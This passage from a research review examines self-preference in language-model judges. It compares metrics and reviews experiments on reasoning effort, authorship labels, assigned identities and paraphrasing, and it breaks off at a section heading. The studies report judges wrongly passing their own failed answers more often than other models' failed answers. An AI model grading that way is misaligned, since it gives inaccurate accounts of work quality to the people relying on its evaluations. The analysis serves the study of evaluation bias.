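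Their conclusion that self-preference weakens in places but never disappears fits GPT-5's results, but not every judge's. Qwen 3 235B's HealthBench ratio fell below 1 in the comparison with models of similar quality. They also fitted a regression to 211,872 HealthBench verdicts, allowing for each judge's leniency and each conversation's difficulty. It showed no overall effect of authorship, because judges that favoured themselves offset those that marked themselves down.

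### Ratios and differences

Ratios and percentage-point gaps can rank the same judges in opposite orders, so a ratio of 20 can't be compared directly with the few percentage points that remained after the proxy comparison. Suppose one judge wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures, which gives a ratio of 20 and a gap of 9.5 points. If another judge wrongly passes 60% of its own failures and 40% of other models' failures, its ratio is only 1.5, but its gap is 20 points.

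This happens with real judges on LiveCodeBench:

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | +36.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | +16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | +13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | +19.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −1.3 |

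By ratio, GPT-oss-120B looks much more biased than Llama 4 Maverick. By gap, Maverick comes out ahead.

A ratio is sensitive to small changes in a low error rate, and it leaves a lenient judge little room to show bias. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 95.8% of unrelated models' failures. Its ratio was 1.03, and would have been only 1.04 if it had passed all of its own failures. A gap is easier to interpret if we want to know how many extra failures a judge passes because they are its own. But it can hide how selective a careful judge is. When an error rate quadruples from 1% to 4%, the gap is only 3 points. Ansari and colleagues raise a similar problem with scores, since half a point from a generous judge doesn't mean the same as half a point from a strict one.

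### Comparison with the proxy results

Expressed as gaps, most of these results are close to those of Roytburg and colleagues. The average gap for the twelve judges is 11.2 points on LiveCodeBench, 5.7 on IFEval and 0.2 on HealthBench. The average remainder in the proxy test, without the GPT results on news summaries, was 4.8 points. Expressed as a ratio, even the largest overall remainder in the proxy test, Llama-3.3-70B's 23.3 points on MMLU, is only 1.55.

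GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench is an exception on either scale. Its gap of 36 points is well above Llama-3.3-70B's remainder.

Several differences between the studies could account for this:

- **Matching.** Unlike the proxy test, the main ratio in the rubric study doesn't match failures by problem. The unrelated models also include much weaker ones, whose mistakes are easier to catch.
- **Models.** GPT-5 is newer and more capable than almost all the judges in the proxy test. Remainders there tended to grow with the size of the judge, so a larger effect in GPT-5 would fit that trend. It would also fit the idea that stronger models make subtler mistakes.
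- **Task.** A LiveCodeBench judge has to work out whether a program passes one particular test. The programming problems in the proxy test are shorter, and the judge only has to choose the better of two programs.
- **Format.** A judge in a pairwise comparison can check a wrong answer against the correct one beside it, which may expose a subtle mistake. A judge with a single answer can't do this.

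The format could also have the opposite effect, because on IFEval Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in pairwise comparisons than with rubrics. They left GPT-5 out of their pairwise experiments because of the cost, so we don't know whether it would show as large a gap when it sees a correct program next to its own.

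## Making the problem easier for the judge

The proxy test keeps the problem the same and changes whose wrong answer the judge sees. An experimenter can also keep the answers the same and make them easier to judge. For example, the experimenter could have the judge work through the problem before it votes, or add a correct solution or more precise criteria to the prompt.

If wrong votes come from difficulty, help should make them rarer for everyone's answers. If the judge favours itself, it should still support its own wrong answers more than other models' wrong answers after the help. Checking this takes four measurements for each judge. Here they are for two invented judges:

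| Votes for a wrong answer over the right one | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A, own answer | 60% | 30% |
| Judge A, proxy answer | 60% | 30% |
| Judge B, own answer | 60% | 30% |
| Judge B, proxy answer | 40% | 10% |

Help halves both judges' harmful rates. Judge A treats all wrong answers alike, while judge B gives its own answers 20 extra points with or without help. An experimenter who measured only the votes for the judges' own answers couldn't tell A from B, so a fall in the harmful rate doesn't favour either explanation.

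Even four measurements can be hard to interpret if the help works too well. Suppose judge B's rate of wrong votes fell to 3% for its own answers and 1% for proxies. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 2, mostly because few wrong votes are left, and B would still pick its own wrong answer three times as often as a proxy. B might also favour itself only when unsure, so the help would remove the favouritism along with the errors. A gap that remains after the help is therefore stronger evidence for self-preference than a vanished gap is against it.

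### Reasoning before the vote

Chen and colleagues measured the harmful rate with three amounts of reasoning. In the first setting, the judge output its verdict at once. In the second, the same model wrote out step-by-step reasoning first, typically 100 to 300 tokens. For the third, they used distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are Llama and Qwen models trained to produce long reasoning. These wrote about 500 tokens per verdict on MMLU and 1,300 on MBPP+. Averaged over five judges in each setting, the harmful rates were:

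| Test | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% |
| MBPP+ | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate in all 15 combinations of judge and test, and long reasoning lowered it further in every one. The size of the drop varied a lot. With step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, but only from 48.1% to 41.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. A judge can use reasoning to redo a calculation but not to work out a fact it never learned, which fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning helps most on tasks that require it.

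Each of the seven opponents has equal weight in these averages, so in some of them a comparison with very few problems counts as much as one with many. That doesn't seem to explain the fall. Against GPT-4o alone, which probably beats these judges on the most problems, the average on MATH500 still dropped from 29.4% to 10.8% with step-by-step reasoning.

However, the voting rule may exaggerate the improvement. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answer in both orders without reasoning, but in only one order after reasoning. Chen and colleagues record opposite votes as a tie, so this problem would no longer count towards the harmful rate. If they had averaged the two votes, the judge's support for its own answer would have fallen only by half.

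Another problem with the long-reasoning column is that the distilled models judged their own answers, not those of the ordinary models. The judge, the wrong answers and the set of failed problems all changed together, so we can't attribute the fall to 11.1% to reasoning alone. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-32B chose its own answer in 56.3% of its losses to Phi-3.5, while the distilled version did so in 2.3%. These percentages suggest that the ordinary model had about 16 losses (9 of 16 is 56.3%) and the distilled one at least 43 (1 of 43 is 2.3%). The distilled model evidently failed more problems that a small model could solve, and its mistakes on those may have been easier to catch.

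Most importantly, Chen and colleagues had no proxy answers, so their results are like the two "own answer" rows in the invented table, where judges A and B look the same.

### Reasoning and proxy answers

Roytburg and colleagues ran their proxy test on five judges that reasoned step by step and found no consistent reduction in self-preference. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B's remainder was 18.9 points with reasoning and 9.4 points without.

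But the 9.4 comes from only 29 problems, compared with 148 for the 18.9. Its p-value of 0.051 implies a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the increase of 9.5 points is less than two standard errors and could be chance. The evidence for Qwen2.5-14B is stronger because its remainder on the same test rose from −2.8 to +18.4 points, which is hard to attribute to chance if the entries are independent.

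Other results go the opposite way. The remainder was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and test, including all five on MMLU. Roytburg and colleagues describe the MMLU results as a rise in self-preference, but that fits only the raw harmful rate, which rose for four of the five judges. Averaging the five judges for each test shows why the two measures disagree:

| Test | Reasoning | Support for own wrong answers | Support for proxies | Remainder (points) |
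|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | No | 37.8% | 35.7% | +2.1 |
| MATH500 | Yes | 36.9% | 28.4% | +8.5 |
| MMLU | No | 56.3% | 43.5% | +12.8 |
| MMLU | Yes | 60.2% | 57.6% | +2.7 |
| MBPP+ | No | 30.9% | 26.1% | +4.8 |
| MBPP+ | Yes | 28.7% | 26.6% | +2.1 |

Each column is rounded separately. On all three tests, support for the judges' own wrong answers changed by only a few points. Support for proxies changed much more on MATH500 and MMLU. With reasoning, the judges rejected other models' wrong answers more often on MATH500 and accepted them more often on MMLU. The smaller remainder on MMLU therefore doesn't mean that reasoning made the judges fairer in any useful sense, since they became worse at rejecting everyone's wrong answers.

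Reasoning may not have caused these changes, because the two conditions used very different samples. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the sample grew from 145 entries to 887. If the test used the same 1,000 questions as Chen and colleagues, 887 can't be the number of questions the model failed, because a model guessing at random among four options would fail only about 750. Some questions probably appear several times, as seemed to happen in the AlpacaEval samples, which makes the two conditions hard to compare.

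The two studies' results differ even on the raw harmful rate, which fell in every case for Chen and colleagues but rose in 8 of 15 cases for Roytburg and colleagues. Since both used the same prompts, models and tests, the difference probably comes from the samples and from counting votes instead of averaging probabilities. A fair test would keep the judge's own answers, the proxies and the reference answers the same and change only whether the judge uses reasoning.

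### When reasoning repeats the mistake

A judge that reasons about a maths problem will often solve it again. If its original error was a slip, it will probably get the right answer this time and reject the wrong one. But if its method wrongly includes the endpoints, it will get 21 again and find that this matches one of the two answers. Reasoning would then make it more confident in its own wrong answer. Gozel's programming judge shows how this could happen.

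This could also increase the remainder without any self-preference. Suppose a judge failed 100 problems, 60 because of misconceptions and 40 because of slips. Without reasoning, it guesses, so it votes for its own wrong answers and for proxies 50% of the time. With reasoning, it solves the problems again:

- On the 40 slips, it now finds the right answer and votes for a wrong one only 5% of the time, whoever wrote it.
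- On the 60 misconceptions, it reaches its old answer again and votes for that answer 95% of the time.
- Proxies for those 60 problems contain different mistakes. The judge's new solution agrees with neither answer, so it still guesses.

The judge's support for its own wrong answers is then 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59%, and its support for proxies is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 32%. The remainder grows from 0 to 27 points, although authorship has no effect.

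The MATH500 averages show a milder version of this pattern, in which support for proxies falls and support for the judges' own answers barely changes. Self-preference could also produce this pattern if reasoning helped a judge find faults in any solution but the judge discounted those in its own. Using proxies with the same wrong final answer as the judge would help separate the two explanations.

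### More effort from reasoning models

Newer models often let the user choose how much they reason before replying. Pombal and colleagues varied this setting for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the instruction-following test IFEval. The ratio is the one from the rubric study, where a value above 1 means that a judge is more lenient towards its own failures:

| Judge | Reasoning effort | Correct verdicts | Ratio (95% interval) |
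|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Low | 90% | 1.71 (0.73–2.78) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 91% | 1.48 (0.46–2.55) |
| GPT-5 | High | 92% | 1.60 (0.57–2.82) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Default | 84% | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Low | 92% | 1.56 (1.15–2.08) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | High | 92% | 1.63 (1.14–2.25) |

Pombal and colleagues conclude that more effort doesn't reduce self-preference and may increase it. For GPT-5, the intervals are too wide to show a change in either direction. Claude's error rate halved between the default and low settings, while its ratio rose from about 1 to about 1.6. The intervals for the two ratios overlap slightly, so even this increase is uncertain.

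A higher ratio doesn't mean that Claude wrongly passed more of its own failures. If reasoning had cut its error rate from 20% to 12% on its own failures and from 20% to 7.5% on other models' failures, the ratio would have risen from 1 to 1.6 even though Claude had become a better judge of both. That pattern would fit self-preference, but it would also fit a judge that misunderstands an instruction the same way it did when writing the answer.

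### Criteria and correct solutions

Even with a precise criterion, the judge still has to work out whether the answer meets it. To decide whether a program passes a particular test, for instance, the judge has to trace what the program does. This may be why several judges in the rubric study still passed more of their own failures under fully objective criteria.

Judges may favour their own answers more when the criteria are vaguer. Pombal and colleagues ran a regression on the HealthBench verdicts to estimate which kinds of criteria make a judge especially lenient towards its own answers. The effect was strong for criteria about communication, global health and emergency referrals, and comparatively weak for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. However, the ground truth is a vote among judges, which is probably least reliable on the most subjective criteria.

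A correct solution gives more help than a criterion does, because the judge no longer has to solve the problem. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested the two kinds of help separately. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers. For 12 of the questions, they graded again without the detailed criteria, and then without the official answer either. (Three of the 12, all writing tasks, never had an official answer.)

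Lin measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. Reliability was 0.880 with everything in place and 0.888 without the criteria, so the criteria added almost nothing once the judges had the official answer. Without the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628. Reliability can fall just because the scores are closer together, but the average score also rose by 0.074 of full marks, apparently because the judges were giving credit for mistakes they could no longer detect.

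The effect of removing the official answer depended on whether a judge could work out the answer itself. On a maths question and one of the civics questions, the judges' scores distinguished the answers as well as before. On questions where the judges could only check an answer against the official one, the spread in scores shrank to about a third of its earlier size. Lin notes that without the official answer, a judge has to answer the question in order to grade it, and reasoning effort also began to matter. With the official answer, effort changed a judge's average score by at most 0.006 of full marks. Without it, Luna's scores differed from the original consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

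This is good evidence that judges rely on their own ability to solve a problem when nobody gives them the solution, as the difficulty explanation requires. It says less about self-preference. With the criteria and official answers available, Luna's judges gave Luna's answers 0.874 of full marks and Sonnet's answers 0.886. Sonnet's judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864. By the earlier arithmetic for two judges, these scores give the sum of the two models' self-preference:

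(0.874 − 0.886) + (0.864 − 0.861) = −0.009.

That is less than a hundredth of full marks, and in the opposite direction from what self-preference would produce. But Lin warns that with one model per family, the experiment can't separate self-preference from the identity of the model. For example, Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's. If Luna gave longer answers higher marks, that could hide a bias toward its own. The answers were also mostly good, so a biased judge had few mistakes to excuse.

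Lin reports these family scores only for grading with the official answers, so we don't know whether the answers removed a bias or there was none to begin with. Running the proxy test with a correct solution in the prompt would be more informative. A judge that had just read that the answer is 19 should be able to reject 21 easily. If it still voted for 21 more often when that answer was its own than when it was another model's, difficulty would be a poor explanation.

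## Changing who the judge is told wrote the answer

An experimenter can keep the problem and both answers the same and change only the line in the prompt about who wrote them. Suppose the prompt labels 21 as the judge's own answer in one run and as another model's in the next. The miscount is equally hard to spot both times, so any consistent difference between the votes has to come from the label rather than from difficulty or quality.

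The proxy test can't guarantee this, because another model's wrong answer is a different text and may contain a different mistake. But a label experiment measures what happens when the prompt tells the judge who wrote the answer, whereas the judges in the earlier experiments read anonymous text.

### Crossing the label with the true author

Labels can be false, so the experimenter can put either label on either text. Here are invented scores out of 10 for the four combinations:

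| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote it | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Another model wrote it | 6.6 | 5.6 |

The label raises the score by 1.0 in both rows, which is its main effect. Differences between texts can't contribute to this effect because each text is compared with itself. The main effect of the true author is 0.4, the difference between the rows. The rows contain different texts, so quality, style and shared misconceptions can all contribute to that difference, as they did in the earlier designs.

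The interaction is the label's effect in the top row minus its effect in the bottom row, here 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. It would be positive if labelling a text as the judge's own raised the score more when the label was true. That might happen if the judge detected that a text labelled as its own didn't read like its own.

### Judging choices instead of prose

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the experiment by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose from a pool of 200 one-sentence constraints for a story, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times. The stories were never written, and all 300 selections use sentences from the same pool, so the phrasing can't reveal which model made a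 selection.

The selections still differed between models. A simple classifier, which compared each selection with the five most similar ones, correctly identified the model that made it 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. It was right about all 30 selections by GPT-5.5 and all 30 by Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3 of the 30 by Mistral Large 3.

Each model then scored all 300 selections three times without labels. The scale ran from 1 to 7, and the four criteria were originality, coherence, how much the parts depend on each other, and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's selections highly too.

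To allow for such differences, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression with a bonus for a judge's own selections, adjusting for the judge's strictness, the selecting model's skill and the individual selection. The bonus was +0.181 with all ten judges and +0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. The researchers left out these two judges because their scores barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of the two judges' scores fell on two adjacent numbers.

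These judges had raw gaps of only +0.04 and −0.08 between own and other selections. They probably matter so much anyway because of how the regression treats a judge that gives everything about the same score. Suppose other judges rate Mistral's selections one point below average, while Mistral gives every selection a 6. Based on the other judges' ratings, the regression predicts that Mistral will give its own selections a 5, so it counts the 6 as a one-point bonus. Mistral's failure to distinguish quality is therefore measured as self-preference.

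Leaving out judges after seeing their scores can look arbitrary, so Chae and colleagues also ran the analysis with all ten, letting the bonus vary by judge (a random slope). The average bonus is still +0.181, but its 95% interval widens from [0.13, 0.23] to [−0.08, 0.44]. It widens because the analysis no longer assumes that all judges share one bonus, which thousands of scores can estimate precisely. Instead, it treats the judges as a sample of ten whose bonuses have a standard deviation of 0.41. The standard error is then about 0.41 / √10 ≈ 0.13, so an average bonus of 0.181 could easily be due to chance.

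The exclusion and the random slope support different conclusions. With the two judges excluded, the average bonus for the other eight is close to zero (+0.003, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.06). With the random slope, judges differ so much that we can't tell whether there is an average bonus. The interval for the eight judges is narrow only because it assumes they all have the same bonus. If they vary as much as all ten do, about ±0.3 would be more realistic. Chae and colleagues conclude that apparent self-preference disappears under these controls. That is fair for the average, but individual judges may still favour their own selections or mark them down.

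### The same selections with labels

For the labelled experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored almost identically without labels, one its own and one another model's. The average scores in a pair differed by at most 0.25 points. There were 40 pairs per judge. The judge scored each selection separately, once under the label "your own selection" and once with the selection attributed to "another language model". These were the average scores:

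| | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own selections | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Other models' selections | 4.91 | 4.48 |

In the regression, the label had an effect of +0.43 points. The effect was smallest for coherence (+0.29) and largest for how much the parts depend on each other (+0.57). Neither the effect of the true author (+0.02) nor the interaction (−0.01) was significant.

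The judges could have favored their own selections and still shown only a small effect of true authorship, because the pairs were matched on each judge's own scores, which would already include any self-preference. If a judge always added half a point to its own selections, the matching would pair them with rivals' selections that were half a point better, and the two scores would still be equal. Chae and colleagues therefore use this result as a check that the matching worked.

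All ten judges gave higher scores under "your own selection". The unlabelled scores give some idea of whether a judge was rewarding its own label or penalising the other one. The first two columns below show the change from the unlabelled score:

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.131 | −0.523 | 0.654 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.302 | −0.339 | 0.641 |
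| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.175 | −0.444 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.147 | −0.386 | 0.533 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.081 | −0.265 | 0.346 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.443 | +0.101 | 0.342 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.126 | −0.195 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.019 | −0.340 | 0.321 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.275 | −0.023 | 0.298 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.192 | −0.384 | 0.192 |

Compared with no label, six of the ten judges gave higher scores when the selection was labelled as their own and lower scores when it was labelled as another model's. DeepSeek and Claude raised their scores for their own label but did not reliably lower them for the other. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for the other label but did not reliably raise them for its own, and Llama lowered its scores under both. On average, "your own selection" added 0.15 points and "another language model" subtracted 0.28, so about two-thirds of the effect is a penalty for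 the other label. This split is less certain than the total because the labelled prompts also mentioned that the selection was meant for a single story, and the unlabelled prompt did not.

A judge that penalises an answer when told "another language model" wrote it may be using the label as a clue to quality rather than favouring itself. The label doesn't identify the model, and a strong judge might reasonably expect an unknown model to choose less well than it does. A label such as "a model as capable as you" would help to test this.

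Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which the same ten models wrote on three topics. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.196, novelty by 0.244 and excitement by 0.206. As a share of the scale's length, the effect on the overall score was less than a third as large as with the story selections. Expected effectiveness didn't change significantly, and feasibility fell by 0.116.

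So judges don't raise every score when told that a proposal is theirs. One possibility is that they consider more novel proposals less feasible.

Telling the judge who wrote the answer has had little effect in some other settings. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) had models rate code and other actions, and found that ratings barely moved when the prompt named the model itself as the author. Ratings rose much more when the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, especially if the model really had written it and the code was wrong. But the two studies may not conflict. Khullar and colleagues describe differences of up to about half a point on a 10-point scale as small, and the 0.43-point difference in the story experiment is not much larger relative to its scale.

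### Names and reputations

Chae and colleagues avoided model names because a name conveys more than whether a text is the judge's own. Earlier label experiments had this problem to varying degrees. Panickssery and colleagues added correct or swapped source labels to pairs of news summaries. On the XSum collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labeled as their own, even when the labels were swapped. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either collection. This was early evidence that a label could override clues in the text about who wrote it, though only for some models and material.

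Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, show how much a name can matter. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post for ten titles, and each then voted for the best post under every title. The labels were absent, correct or false. This is how often the judges voted for their own posts:

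| Judge | No label | Correct label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% (as Gemini) |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (as Claude) |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% (as ChatGPT), 18.5% (as Gemini) |

Gemini's support for its own posts fell by 34 points when they were correctly labelled, then recovered when they were labelled as Claude's. If judges simply favoured posts they believed were their own, the correct label should have raised Gemini's support. All three judges gave their own posts few votes when the label was "Gemini", so the name seems to make every judge, including Gemini, less likely to vote for a text.

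In one false-label condition, Gemini gave 51.4% of its votes to posts labelled "Claude", and Claude gave 54.2% to posts labelled "ChatGPT". In both cases the judge had written the posts itself. These figures don't fit Saraf and colleagues' statement that the judges in that condition consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own.

We can roughly separate the effect of a name's reputation from the effect of the name being the judge's own by comparing judges. Correct labels raised Claude's support for its own posts by 13.3 points, but they also raised ChatGPT's support for Claude's posts by 11 points. Only about 2 points of Claude's increase are specific to Claude, and with ten titles that difference is far too small to be evidence of self-preference.

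### Telling a model that it is another model

An experimenter can also change what the prompt tells the judge about its own identity, instead of relabelling the text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) turned to this method after a replication failed. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji gave GPT-4o a list of good and bad words and asked it to write "GPT" or a rival's name after each one. On the public website, it matched the words in its own favour 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the programming interface that researchers normally use, the figures were 51% and 53%, close to chance.

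Lehr and colleagues suspected that the website's hidden instructions identified the model as ChatGPT and that the programming interface left this out. When they added one line stating GPT-4o's true identity, its preference for "GPT" over Gemini returned, at 94%. When the line instead said that it was Gemini, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" in only 0.2% of cases. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was told that it was ChatGPT, its preference for itself fell from 99% to 56% but did not reverse.

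They also tested whether mentioning a name was enough to create the preference. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT, and often increased the preference for the rival. Models also favoured "Kingo", a made-up language model, when the prompt told them they were Kingo. Kingo has no reputation that could explain this result.

The models may have been playing the role that the prompt assigned. Lehr and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, and the results changed little. But a model can follow both instructions by playing a ChatGPT that considers itself neutral, so the test doesn't rule out role-playing.

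Their last experiments used decisions that look more like judging. In one, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot that ran on either GPT or Gemini. When the prompt told it that it was ChatGPT, it rated the GPT version 0.15 points higher on a 7-point scale. When the prompt told it that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version 0.55 points lower. The total shift is

0.15 − (−0.55) = 0.70 points.

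This subtraction removes the reputation problem in the blog-post experiment. If GPT-4o considered Gemini safer for some other reason, that belief would lower the GPT version's rating under both identities and cancel out. The 0.70-point shift is the largest of twelve, which cover two models and three kinds of decision. All twelve go in the expected direction and average about 0.3 points.

None of this involved a model judging its own answers. Most of the questions also had no correct answer, so the results can't show whether an assigned identity would make a judge accept a mistake. They do suggest a useful control for named labels, which is to vary the judge's assigned identity as well. Any favour that depends on whether the label matches that identity can't be due to the reputation of either name.

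### Hiding the author by rewording

The opposite approach is to make the judge's own text harder to recognise. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, did this with the QuALITY questions about long passages, where each answer came with a short explanation. They had an outside model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms, then looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the competing one was right.

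If a misconception had produced the judge's vote, two synonyms should make no difference, because the answer still makes the same claim. But the judges picked the correct answer more often after the change. These are the results for four additional judges that Mahbub and Feng tested as a check:

| Judge | Correct votes before | Correct votes after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
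| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Rewording an answer, unlike changing its label, can change its quality. An awkward synonym makes an answer slightly worse, so even an impartial judge might favor it less. To check for this, Mahbub and Feng had thirty people compare 500 answers with their reworded versions, and found no overall preference. The judges also reacted more strongly to the rewording of their own answers than to the rewording of other models' answers, which a general loss of quality wouldn't explain.

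Random changes of vote could still account for part of the improvement. When a judge is right only 27% of the time, random flips correct more votes than they spoil. If rewording flipped a tenth of its votes at random, it would be right in 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.1 = 32% of cases, a gain of about 5 points without any reduction in favouritism. Random flips can't explain GLM-4.5-Air's improvement, because it started above 50% and they would have made it less accurate.

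The evidence is strongest for code, because a program can check that rewriting hasn't changed what the code does. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle faulty solutions written by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, then discarded the 2% whose output changed. When each Llama model compared its own faulty solutions with correct ones by GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 39% to 50% after restyling, while Llama-3.1-70B's stayed at 37%. Accuracy rose or held steady against every other opponent, although some of these samples are very small. Restyling might also make a bug easier to see, even if it doesn't change what the program does.

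Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. They attribute the rise to the judge picking the answer it agrees with once both sound like its own. They treat this as a deeper form of self-preference, but a shared misconception would have the same effect.

Paraphrasing can also damage the text. The judge has to restate a correct argument that it failed to find on its own, and it may leave out the decisive step or make the argument less convincing. Having a third model paraphrase both answers would be a fairer test, if a program or people then confirmed that neither answer had lost anything.

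### Labels on problems of known difficulty

Label experiments show that naming an author can change a judge's verdict. They don't show that unlabelled votes on hard problems have the same cause, because an anonymous prompt doesn't name an author. Roytburg and colleagues found that apparent self-preference is concentrated on tasks the judge fails at. Chae and colleagues couldn't test whether labels matter more on such tasks, because the story selections have no right answers. They list problems with verifiable answers among the cases they leave open.

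Two invented judges show what a labelled experiment can miss. Both compare a wrong answer with a correct one on problems that are hard for them, and the table gives their votes for the wrong answer:

| Wrong answer | Label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | None | 60% | 52% |
| Another model's | None | 46% | 52% |
| Either one | "Your own answer" | 62% | 62% |
| Either one | "Another model's answer" | 45% | 45% |

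With labels, the two judges behave identically, and both give 17 points more support to an answer labelled as their own. Without labels, A supports its own wrong answers almost as strongly as when they are labelled "your own answer", and treats other models' answers as if they were labelled as another model's. The self-reference explanation predicts this. B votes the same way whoever wrote the answer, so authorship doesn't affect its unlabelled votes, even though a label can.

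The missing experiment would therefore include unlabelled votes and repeat all six conditions on easy and hard problems that have an answer key. To measure how hard each problem is for a particular judge, the experimenter could have that judge attempt it many times and count the failures. The other model's answers should contain the same mistakes as the judge's own, since otherwise a shared misconception could produce A's 14-point gap without labels. But a misconception would not make the gap disappear when both answers carry the same label.

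To find out whether a label matters more on hard problems, one could fit

log-odds of a wrong vote = constant + a × own label + b × hard problem + c × (own label × hard problem),

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and "own label" and "hard problem" are each 1 or 0. On easy problems the label adds a, and on hard ones it adds a + c. Percentages would be misleading here because, as with the DBG scores, the same bias has its largest effect when the judge is close to guessing.

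If c were positive, the judge would be relying on the label most when it couldn't work out the answer. If c were near zero and a were large, the label would influence the judge even on problems it can solve, which would be more worrying for anyone who uses a model to check work labeled as its own.

One convenient way to set the difficulty is to change how close the wrong answer is to the right one, as Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The wrong option usually differed from the true latitude by 50%, but they reduced the difference to 6.25% for stronger models. Each model then chose again, with its first answer either visible in the conversation or replaced by "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first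 answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden.

That result doesn't isolate authorship, because hiding the answer also removes a hint about which option to choose. With a small change to the task, the prompt could always show the same wrong latitude and attribute it to the judge, to another model or to nobody. A bare number has no style to recognise and no working to judge, so only the attribution would differ between conditions. The experimenter could then move the two options closer together and see whether the attribution matters more as the question gets harder.

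## Whether the judge can tell which text is its own

Without a label, a judge can favour an answer for being its own only if something in the text reveals the author. The judge might recognise the answer, meaning it would identify the answer as its own if asked, and favour it for that reason. Or the answer might just be familiar, because it uses the words and steps the judge would have used, and the judge prefers such text whoever wrote it.

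Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which depends on the probability p that a model assigns to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it from tokens to which it gave high probability.

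A judge that relies on familiarity should favour another model's answer as much as its own if both are equally predictable, whereas one that relies on recognition should do so only when it mistakes the other answer for its own.

Perplexity combines familiarity of phrasing and familiarity of claims in one number. Familiar phrasing can lead to self-preference, which includes favouring answers that resemble the judge's own. But it is poor evidence of situational awareness, because a judge can favour familiar phrasing without any knowledge of itself. Familiar claims can reflect a mistake in the judge's reasoning. A model that counts the endpoints by mistake assigns a higher probability to "21" than to "19" at the end of the solution, so the correct answer gets a higher perplexity. If the judge then votes for 21, the cause is a shared misconception, which belongs to the difficulty explanation.

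### Training a judge to recognise its summaries

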